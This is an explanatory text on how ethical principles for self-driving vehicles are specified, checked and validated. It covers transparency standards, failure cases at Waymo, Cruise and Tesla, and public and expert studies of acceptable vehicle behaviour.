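Two proposals would make explanation part of the design. The first is IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE that grades the transparency of an autonomous system from 0 to 5. It sets separate grades for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, since each group needs different information. One of the higher grades for users requires the system to explain on request what it has just done. A passenger might learn that the car stopped for a cyclist,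 while an investigator would also need to know when it detected the cyclist and which other manoeuvres it considered. A company that advertises a car as "transparent" should therefore specify which of these groups it is transparent to.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box, a device that would run continuously, like a flight recorder, and store a machine's internal state as well as its sensor data. In a car with an explicit rulebook, it could save the score of each candidate manoeuvre, so that an investigator could see, for example, that the car rejected a wide overtake because of a solid line. An end-to-end network may not produce such scores.

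Neither proposal has become a normal requirement for cars. IEEE 7001 is voluntary, and Winfield's group has developed the black box mainly for social robots and drafted an open specification for them. Vehicle regulators have written their own recorder rules, which focus on crashes and on who was in control. To check ethical commitments, a regulator could add a short list of ordinary events that also trigger a recording, such as a close pass or a deliberate breach of a traffic rule, and require the company to keep enough data to replay them.

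## Three cases in which conduct and principle came apart

Crash and violation records seldom show why a vehicle did something wrong. But after a serious or repeated failure, American safety agencies can demand a company's internal data and analysis, and some of this becomes public. In each of the three cases below, the failure occurred at a different stage between principle and conduct. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, breaking a rule the company accepted. A Cruise robotaxi misjudged a collision, then dragged an injured woman along the road during a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe. Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because they were designed to, even though this was illegal.

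### Waymo's cars and school buses

Children often cross the road in front of a stopped school bus, so Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped when a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. Waymo accepted this rule and designed its cars to wait. It had also designed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses.

Waymo told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that stopping for school buses came into conflict with giving way to priority vehicles after a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Cars waiting at a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The feature for giving way to priority vehicles predated the release but had not caused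 this behaviour before.

A rulebook would have to rank staying stopped for the children above keeping out of the bus's way, which is the order Waymo's fix established. An automatic check could have found the error before release by running each new version through recorded stops at school buses and failing any version in which the car moved while the stop arm was out. Engineers would have to repeat the check for every release, even one that doesn't touch the code for school buses, because in this case they had changed the prediction method and the fault appeared in how the car obeyed a traffic law.

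Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Michigan Public (2025) reported that an Atlanta television station also aired video in September of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and named media reports as the reason in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses filmed the violations. The fault would not have appeared in crash statistics, because Waymo knew of no collision connected with it.

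Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). They counted 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

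Those five violations show that Waymo had reassured the district too early. They do not prove that the fix failed, because Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old software.

The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road for about eight hours a day, around the start and end of school, until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall changed nothing in the cars because they all already had the new software.

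The violations became less frequent but did not stop. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by early March. If each ticket was for one violation, there were six in the 15 weeks after the lawyers' letter, down from 19 in the 13 weeks before it.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the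 stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The November fix could not have prevented this, because it changed the software's priorities, but the assistant made the mistake. The car stopped, sent its question to the assistant and acted on the answer, so it would have passed a test of the software alone. To find the weakness, testers would have to show assistants many recorded bus stops and count the wrong answers. They might also question a design in which one person can cancel a correct stop. If an assistant wrongly answers "No" once in 200 cases, requiring two assistants to agree would reduce this to once in 40,000, provided their mistakes were independent.

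NHTSA had asked about this part of the system a month before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the defect, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The news site Bot Mutiny, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), adds that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

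The fact that most violations came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 40 violations in those two months and 54 in the nine school months that followed. Most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 20 to 6. To calculate the violation rate per encounter, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, and it asked the company for that figure in December 2025.

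Waymo defended its record in a statement to The Independent, citing its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. That doesn't answer the complaint about school buses, since vehicles can pass them illegally without hitting anyone.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". After a fine, a company's cars can repeat the violation until engineers find the cause and release new software. That update then corrects every car, while a ticket corrects at most the driver who receives it.

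### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her with a left wheel and stopped. It then drove towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

The manoeuvre that dragged her was a safety feature. The German Ethics Commission wanted vehicles to reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency, and Cruise had designed its cars to do something similar after a crash. According to Cruise's recall papers, a car would often pull over out of traffic and would otherwise stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped door, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash.

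Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed what the car had detected and concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The robotaxi slowed slightly just before it hit the woman, who then fell out of view of its lidar. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and moved the car forward at 7.7 mph. Exponent also found that the car failed to detect the woman's location and miscalculated its own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

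Acting on those mistaken beliefs, the car pulled over as designed, so a proof like those for the unmanned aircraft would have held even while the car was dragging her.

Cruise's engineers could have caught the problem by asking what would happen if the collision detector was wrong. Pulling over after hitting a person may drag them, which is much worse than blocking a lane by staying put after a scrape. The car should therefore have moved only if it had good evidence that nobody was underneath. If a pedestrian was in front of the car a second ago and has vanished from the sensors, that is a strong reason to stay still.

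Engineers could have tested this on a track, with a dummy lying in front of the car or partly under it. The situation was too rare to wait for in ordinary driving. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might have recurred once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Three minutes after the impact, the car transmitted a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging, according to the timeline in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars*. Other footage soon showed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met with the San Francisco mayor's office the next day, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Cruise Didn't Admit To Pedestrian Crash Because Of A Bad Internet Connection*.

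Cruise held several briefings for regulators and other officials on 3 October. It later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had disclosed at them. In a statement on the firm's findings, Cruise said that staff had intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly and in full. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, because they assumed officials would ask about it.

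Other officials did see the full video. According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report, employees said they had played it without problems for the city's police, fire and transport agencies, and that NHTSA had received the file right after its meeting.

The California DMV said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the car moved off again, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, though the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that it mentioned the dragging in a later one, the "30-Day Report". In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

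Smith also points out a limit of Quinn Emanuel's investigation. The firm's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors.

Bonnefon and colleagues treat explaining what happened, and one's own part in it, as an ethical duty. Playing a video and waiting for questions would fall short of that duty even if the connection were perfect. An auditor could have looked for this weakness before any crash by asking who in the company writes the first report to a regulator and what it must contain.

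NHTSA also examined whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians in general, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall Cruise filed on 7 November 2023 dealt with what a car does after a collision, so it did not address the complaint about how much room the cars gave people in crosswalks before any contact.

### Tesla's rolling stops

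The Tesla case involved a driver assistance system at SAE level 2. A human had to watch the road and was legally responsible for the driving, so it was not an automated driving system (ADS). The case is still useful because nobody disputes what the designers intended.

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that had a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. The cars could drive through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph, although American traffic law requires a complete stop. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, they would do this only if the driver had switched the function on, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

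Drivers could read about this behaviour in the menu where they chose a driving style. NHTSA discussed the function with Tesla in two meetings that January, and Tesla agreed to disable it with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

The cars did what their specification required, so checking them against it would have found nothing wrong. The problem would have been clear within minutes to anyone who compared the specification with a traffic code. But American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no outsider had to make that comparison before release, and the feature had been on public roads for more than a year. Under type approval, an authority could have objected before any customer used the feature.

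Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that there was no safety issue because the car slowed down and continued only if the view was clear and nobody was there. Many human drivers do the same, but a rolling stop breaks a rule to save a few seconds, and Bonnefon and colleagues accept such breaches only for safety. Musk's defence also depends on the software detecting everyone near the junction. Stopping gives the software more time to detect a child it missed at first, whereas a car rolling at 5.6 mph travels 2.5 metres every second.

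Tesla's later software led to similar complaints. In February 2023 the company recalled about 363,000 vehicles, partly because the system could still enter stop-sign junctions without stopping completely. In October 2025 it introduced a faster driving profile called "Mad Max", and NHTSA contacted the company after drivers reported that their cars were speeding. These profiles resemble the altruistic-to-egoistic dial that Reed and colleagues reject, because the user saves time while others bear most of the added risk.

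Waymo has also made its driverless cars more assertive. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), they will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Waymo argues that traffic rules can conflict, since a car that waits behind the truck obstructs traffic. That is a better argument than Tesla had, because no second rule required Tesla's cars to keep moving at a stop sign.

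The same article includes a second-hand account of a Waymo car that slowed down at a junction but did not stop completely. If this happened, a bystander could not tell why. The car might have misread the scene, as Cruise's did, put a less important rule first, as Waymo's cars did at school buses, or done what its designers wanted. An investigator would need both the specification and the car's log to find out.

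### Mechanisms and frequencies

Case reports are useful for finding mechanisms and missed checks, but they don't show how common a failure is, partly because failures become public only if somebody has evidence of them. Austin's school buses film the cars that pass them illegally, but few cyclists film every car that overtakes them, so a fault that made cars pass cyclists too closely could last much longer before anybody outside the company noticed.

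Even a full count of violations would not give the rate at which Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses. Vehicles of all kinds now make a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the Austin school district, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. If that figure covers the same period as Waymo's 25 tickets, Waymo's cars accounted for about one pass in 280. That would be worse than average if they made up less than one in 280 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and better if they made up more.

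We can learn even less about frequency from a single event. If a fleet has one collision of a certain kind over some distance, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to about 5.6 times that rate. Cruise's own estimate of how often collisions like its own happen spans a factor of ten.

Companies also write much of the record. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it recalled, while the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by then. Some of those violations may have had other causes or never led to a citation that Waymo linked to the fault, but outsiders cannot tell without the logs.

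A regulator can still act on a failure mechanism without knowing how often it occurs. It could require every manufacturer to show what its car does when a dummy is lying under the front bumper, or when a remote assistant wrongly reports that a school bus has no active signals. One failure would disprove a safety case's claim that the car always handles that situation.

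## What the public and experts say the principles should require

Comparing Tesla's specification with a traffic code was enough to find the fault behind its rolling stops. But no traffic code specifies how patiently a car should follow a cyclist, or how much risk a bus should impose on its passengers to spare a pedestrian. A manufacturer can choose answers, build a car that follows them exactly, and still find that most people reject them. Researchers have therefore tried to validate the answers by asking the public and experts what they would endorse.

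The best-known attempt to find out what the public thinks is the Moral Machine experiment (2018), in which people around the world chose who should die in imaginary crashes. In one, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills its three passengers, one of them a boy. The answers varied between cultures. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) recounts critics' objections that such dilemmas almost never happen and that they drew attention away from wider ethical concerns. Later studies have looked more at everyday driving.

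### A survey and two workshops about a bus

In the Ethical Roads project, Reed and colleagues asked people to imagine that their council had introduced a small self-driving bus. It carried up to 12 passengers at up to 25 mph, had no driver on board and had passed a government certification scheme. In late 2022, more than 2,000 people, most of whom had found the survey through Facebook, rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The team analysed 1,502 responses after discarding poor-quality ones.

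| The bus should... | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| share its data with government investigators after a crash | 8.94 |
| not break the rules of the road to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| break the rules of the road to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if this risks injuring passengers | 6.96 |
| put its passengers first if it can't avoid hitting another vehicle | 5.23 |
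| take more risks to catch up after a delay | 3.39 |

Fifteen people then attended one of two three-hour workshops in London. They discussed a bus that edges into oncoming traffic to stay on time, and one that brakes hard for an elderly pedestrian and throws its standing passengers off balance. At the end they ranked eight considerations. On average, the safety of other road users came first and cost came last. Trust in manufacturers and regulators came second, followed by legality, which the organisers defined as obeying the rules of the road "at all times".

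Reed and colleagues were intrigued that workshop participants wanted the bus always to obey the rules, while survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to causing an injury. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions. The junction scenario was a choice between obeying the rules and being punctual, and survey respondents also opposed breaking rules to save time. One workshop participant who said the bus shouldn't break the law immediately thought of an exception, a traffic light stuck on red. The two groups did disagree about ambulances. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let one pass. Most people in the second workshop did not, but that workshop had only seven participants.

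The team's scoring of the survey also made legality look less important than it was. For each consideration, the team averaged people's agreement with the relevant statements, counting some of them as negative. A respondent might give 10 both to obeying the rules when traffic is building up and to breaking them to avoid a collision. If the first answer counts for legality and the second against it, they cancel out, and the respondent gets the same score as someone with no opinion who answers 5 to both. Yet the first respondent has a clear order of priority (safety, then law, then time), which an engineer could write directly into a rulebook.

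The project ended with five "ethical red lines", including that self-driving vehicles should protect all road users equally. Despite the label, participants did not fully agree on this one. The organisers asked what a self-driving bus should do if a dog is in the road and a moped is following too closely. One participant would rather endanger the moped rider than the dog, because the rider was breaking the law. Another insisted that the bus "must protect everyone, even stupid people". The first participant's answer contradicts the German Ethics Commission's rule that software must accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people.

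### Fitting a goal function to people's choices

Reed and colleagues had hoped to derive an ethical goal function, but concluded that people disagreed too much on many topics to settle on a formula. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) produced such a function in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* by estimating the weights from people's choices instead of asking them to agree.

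They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each participant saw 24 pairs of outcomes of a car's decision and picked one outcome or neither. The outcomes differed in six attributes:

- physical harm
- psychological harm
- how far the injured person was responsible for the situation
- "fair innings", meaning how much of a full life that person had already lived
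- whether the car broke the law
- environmental harm

The team used a multinomial logit model, which gives each outcome a utility U by adding up the weights of its attributes. The probability that somebody picks outcome A over outcome B or neither is

P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(neither))

A computer then searches for the weights that make the participants' choices most probable. For example, if people usually avoid outcomes in which the car breaks the law, law-breaking gets a negative weight.

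Gros and colleagues describe the fit as strong, with a rho-squared of 0.43 for severe situations and 0.46 for mild ones. A model that treats all three answers as equally likely scores 0 on this measure. But participants picked "neither" only 3.4% of the time, and a model based only on that fact would already score about 0.26. A more useful test is predicting choices that were not used to fit the function. It predicted 63.8% of these correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

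Disagreement between participants limits how high that figure could go, because no single set of weights can match people who choose differently in the same scene. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Two participants gave the same answer to about 62% of the scenes, compared with about 47% by chance. Gros and colleagues regard such disagreement as a normal feature of ethics, and suggest that future work could fit several functions for groups with different values.

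The main experiment also did not test the part of the function that a designer would most need. If one outcome involves at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, a fixed rule picks the first. The weights matter only when both outcomes fall in the same severity group. The fixed rule comes from a pilot study, and participants in the main experiment never had to choose between the groups because the team expected physical harm to outweigh everything else.

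Serious injury and death are in the same group, so the function relies on its weights to compare them, which can produce a disturbing result. The table uses the published weights for severe situations and assumes the outcomes are otherwise identical. A higher total is better.

| Outcome | Physical harm | Legality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car seriously breaks the law and somebody is badly injured | 0.455 | −1.87 | −1.415 |
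| The car obeys the law and somebody dies | −0.697 | 0 | −0.697 |

The function ranks the death above the alternative, and it is hard to believe that the participants would do the same. All of them said that a car should always take physical harm into account, while only 13% said the same of legality. The individual weights are unreliable, because some overlapped so much that the team later simplified the model. Still, an engineer who installed them could truthfully say that they came from the public. Gros and colleagues call the function a first step. They next plan to show people its decisions in simulated scenes, along with the reasons for them, which should expose results that people would reject.

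### Experts on overtaking a cyclist

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry. All but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The experts named 13 kinds of reason that should influence a vehicle's manoeuvres, ranging from traffic law and fairness to emissions and passengers' comfort.

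The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. The interviewers asked what would happen next. Some expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because its makers would have programmed it to obey the law. Others expected a human driver to take over and overtake, which could not happen in a driverless robotaxi.

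Several experts also said what the car should do. All but one wanted it to overtake the cyclist, arguing that a car close behind can make a cyclist anxious and that holding up traffic can create risks of its own. The exception, the only specialist in law, thought the car should stay behind. The interviewers did not ask every expert this question, so the split was not 17 to 1.

From these answers, Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines. The first is that safety always takes priority. The second is that when strict obedience to the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is "fully maintained". The third is that obeying the law remains the default, with limited exceptions. Bonnefon and colleagues would reject the second guideline because they accept breaking a traffic rule only for safety. The second guideline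 is also difficult to apply. In the earlier illustrative table, crossing the line carried twice the injury risk of waiting, though both risks were tiny. If "fully maintained" is taken literally, the car would have to stay behind the cyclist, which is not what most of these experts wanted. The guideline therefore needs to state how much added risk is acceptable.

The public seems to disagree with the experts about almost the same manoeuvre. People strongly agreed with the Ethical Roads statement that self-driving vehicles should not break rules to avoid holding up traffic, which gave the example of crossing double white lines to pass a cyclist riding at 14 mph. But the statement did not mention an empty lane or the cyclist's anxiety. The experts may have been more permissive because they know more about driving, or because they had seen that nothing was coming. Showing both groups the same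 video would help distinguish between these explanations.

### What "careful and competent" means to the public

The British government commissioned research on what people understand by "careful and competent", the standard of human driving that its law sets for self-driving vehicles. It chose deliberative workshops, which give participants time to learn about a topic and discuss trade-offs before they form a view, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). The department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each place. Two of the researchers, Nick Reed and Edward Houghton, had also worked on Ethical Roads.

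In the workshops, participants questioned an expert, sorted cards that described driving scenarios, and discussed which evidence of safety they would trust. The share who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 45% to 17%.

Many people changed their minds when they learned that the benchmark was higher than average driving. The organisers showed them a graph that ran from dangerous driving up to careful and competent driving, with the average driver below the top. The researchers concluded that people accepted the benchmark only on this understanding, and recommended defining it as the standard of "the very best drivers". But "careful and competent" is already the legal test of whether a human driver is driving safely, and the law expects every driver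 to pass it. Participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one in the Act. A regulator could not cite the 73% in support of authorising a car that drove only as well as an ordinary safe driver.

Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Casualty statistics mainly reinforced what people already believed. People who trusted other drivers thought the numbers were proportionate to the amount of driving, while people who didn't trust them thought the numbers were high. In Norfolk, drivers wanted self-driving cars to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and worried that overcautious cars would frustrate everyone else. Non-drivers there wanted the cars to follow the Highway Code very closely, except to avoid an accident.

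Participants agreed more about who should do the checking. They wanted the government to set the standard and distrusted information directly from manufacturers. When asked which type of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety data. A company that certified itself against ISO 39003 would probably not reassure them.

### How much weight the answers can bear

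A survey can show how common an opinion is only if its respondents resemble the public. The 1,502 people who responded through a Facebook link about self-driving buses may not, and the size of the sample does not correct for that. Interviews and workshops are better at uncovering reasons. One Ethical Roads participant put the safety of other road users above that of passengers because only the passengers had chosen to take the risk. A regulator can assess that argument even if only one person made it.

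Small groups miss minority views, however. If one person in 20 holds a view, a random group of 15 has a 46% chance of including nobody who holds it, compared with about 1% for a group of 84. Recruitment can make this worse. The Norfolk workshop for non-drivers had the lowest attendance of the six, partly because the journey to the venue put people off. Yet people who find travel difficult are among those who might gain most from self-driving vehicles.

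Many people also know little about the risks they are asked to weigh. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was less than half the official figure. People who underestimate these casualties will also underestimate how many a safer vehicle could prevent.

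Workshops can correct such mistakes, but the organisers choose what participants learn, as the graph of driving quality shows. More time and a wider range of speakers would make participants less dependent on a single presentation. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* brought together more than 150 people in five places in 2018. Each attended three workshops over several weeks, which gave them time to think about what they had heard and come back with objections.

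Participants may also picture different things from the same description. Reed and colleagues noticed this in their workshops and suggest computer simulations that adjust to people's answers. If one person thinks it is safe for a bus to pull out into a six-second gap in traffic, the next person sees a slightly shorter gap. After enough rounds, researchers might find that 90% of people accept six seconds and 50% accept four. An engineer could test a bus against either number, but someone would still have to decide whether the bus should satisfy 90% of people or half of them.

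Simulations can influence the answers too. Earlier research by Gros and colleagues found that more immersive presentations tended to make people's judgements more utilitarian. Neither text nor animation is neutral, so researchers should present the same choice in several ways and be cautious about any preference that changes with the format. People's reactions to real vehicles are a further check.

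### Whether a majority can settle the question

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, and a majority can prefer something unfair. Suppose that letting self-driving cars go faster past crossings would save 95 out of 100 residents a minute each per day but double the risk to the other five, who use wheelchairs. A large majority might vote for the faster cars, but that would not make them fair to the five. The faster cars would also violate the European expert group's rule if they raised the five residents' risk above that of conventional driving.

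People's choices can also conflict with their considered opinions, so it is not always clear which preference to count. Participants in the Dutch experiment tended to protect younger people at the expense of older ones. Yet several described age as an ethically problematic basis for a decision, and some said they might answer differently if they saw the same scene again. A model fitted only to their choices would reproduce the preference for younger people, whether or not participants would stand by it.

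Averaging people's answers can even produce a decision that nobody wants. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the solid line, the car crossed the line when the weight on injury risk was between about 2.2 and 40 points. If half the public would assign 1 point, which makes the car squeeze past, and the other half would assign 60, which makes it wait, the average is 30.5, so the car crosses the line.

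Supporters of public consultation can reply that they never claimed to discover moral truth. Reed's team wants goal functions to have "democratic legitimacy". Affected communities would help shape the function, a government agency would oversee the process, and people who disliked the result could say so when they voted. Gros and colleagues similarly point out that democracies function even though their citizens hold different values. Speed limits already work this way. Most people accept that an elected government may set a limit and later change it, even though hardly anybody thinks that driving at 30 mph is morally right and 31 is wrong.

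This reply is convincing where several answers are defensible, such as how long a car should wait behind a cyclist. It is weaker where a choice would take away somebody's basic protection, which is why democracies also protect some rights from a simple majority. On age, the appeal to legitimacy counts against the survey, because Germany's elected parliament passed the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics and 87 people on a Dutch campus have no mandate to overturn it. A body that answers to the public must make such decisions, though it can use studies like these to inform them.

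Legitimacy also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. Almost everyone supports putting safety first, but that phrase could describe either a car that waits behind a cyclist or one that squeezes past, depending on how much risk is tolerated. A government could publish the proposed risk tolerance and weights, along with videos of what a car would do under each option. Cyclists who saw the car squeeze past could then object to the specific settings that allowed it.

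## How other road users perceive the vehicles they meet

People may approve a car's settings in a consultation and still be frightened when they meet the car. Pedestrians cannot see its risk tolerance or weights, so they have to guess what it will do next from its speed, how early it slows down and where it stops. Drivers use the same signals on purpose. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) says that driving slowly or quickly to show one's intentions is a fundamental skill that computers struggle with. Barry Brown, who leads the university's research on the subject, explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) that road users combine such movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

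### Safe braking that looks dangerous

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing and two cars approach, one after the other, at 50 km/h. The first starts to brake gently when it is 49 metres away. The second keeps its speed until it is 17 metres away, then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. Both stop about a metre short of the crossing, and neither breaks the law. But a human driver who took a second to react at 17 metres, then braked just as hard, would reach the crossing at about 45 km/h. The pedestrian doesn't know that the second car reacts faster than a person, so it is sensible to jump back.

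A car's log records its speed but not what a pedestrian understood. Engineers can use early braking as a stand-in for reassurance, but only pedestrians can show them how early the car needs to brake. British law also considers the effect on other people. Reed and colleagues note that a driver commits the offence of driving without reasonable consideration only if the driving inconveniences others. They argue that an automated car might fall below this standard simply by behaving differently from what others have come to expect.

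What road users expect of a vehicle depends partly on the other vehicles they meet. Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards common ethical and safe 'behaviour' standards for automated vehicles* that without a common understanding of safe behaviour, each manufacturer will develop its own driving style. A pedestrian who has learned that one company's robotaxis always brake early could mistake another company's late braking for a refusal to stop, a problem that testing either model alone would not reveal.

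### Comparing driving on screen

Researchers can use video to show the same manoeuvre to many people. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) made 576 clips of a simulated car driving through 92 traffic scenarios. Most of the team worked at Motional, a self-driving company. They recruited 65 people online, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience, showed them pairs of clips from the same scenario and asked which clip showed more reasonable driving. This produced 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

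The team measured agreement on each pair as

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who chose each clip. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. In 45% of the pairs, a was above 0.8, which means that more than nine in ten people chose the same clip. In 11%, the vote was 60 to 40 or closer.

Helou and colleagues then compared these answers with a rulebook of 14 rules, which experts had written without seeing the answers. One rule, on perceived safety, requires the car to slow down enough to acknowledge a person in its path. A car can break this rule while keeping the required distance. The late-braking car at the crossing might well break it.

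The rulebook agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank, while the median participant agreed with the crowd on 84.1%. Even where people were almost unanimous, the rulebook went against them in about one pair in eight. (For this figure, the team used a simple trained model to decide the pairs that the rulebook left unranked.)

Some of these disagreements point to specific corrections. In one pair of clips, 33 of 34 people preferred the car that committed the worse violation of the rule on clearance from pedestrians, apparently because the other car was going much faster. The rule already required more room at higher speeds, but the increase was too small. In another pair, all the participants preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranked the second car higher because it gave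 priority to staying on the correct side of the road. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher-ranked rule, much as Wongpiromsarn's tolerance does.

Training a model on the crowd's answers also has risks. In one pair, two of the trained models rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, although 29 of 34 people had chosen hitting the vehicle. Some of the other five may not have realised what they were choosing, because the animation did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

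The clips contained no bicycles, traffic lights or bad weather, and the other road users in them did not react to the car. Helou and colleagues also point out that people find it hard to judge speed from a simulation. The participants were experienced drivers who only watched the clips, so their answers can show that a planner's choices seem reasonable to drivers, but a cyclist directly in front of the car might judge those choices differently.

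In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian and Azad (2025) surveyed 116 people online about how safe they would feel if an automated golf cart behaved in various ways in a crowded space without marked lanes. Respondents still expected the cart to follow common traffic rules around groups of pedestrians. Familiar rules probably make a vehicle easier to predict even where no law imposes them.

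### Telling a machine from a human driver

In a driving simulator, people can react to a vehicle as well as judge it. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants merged from a slip road into traffic that included automated vehicles. Several found some of the vehicles aggressive or hard to read. One wrote that the yellow cars behaved normally and called the green and grey ones "aggressive, reckless"; the yellow cars were human-driven and the others were automated.

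The participants had no clear information about which vehicles were automated, so their comments probably reflect the driving itself. However, a participant who associated grey cars with aggression might have judged the next grey car more harshly. All the participants reported changing their own driving in response to the other vehicles, and some sped up to merge in front. A car that seems aggressive may therefore face more difficult traffic than one that doesn't.

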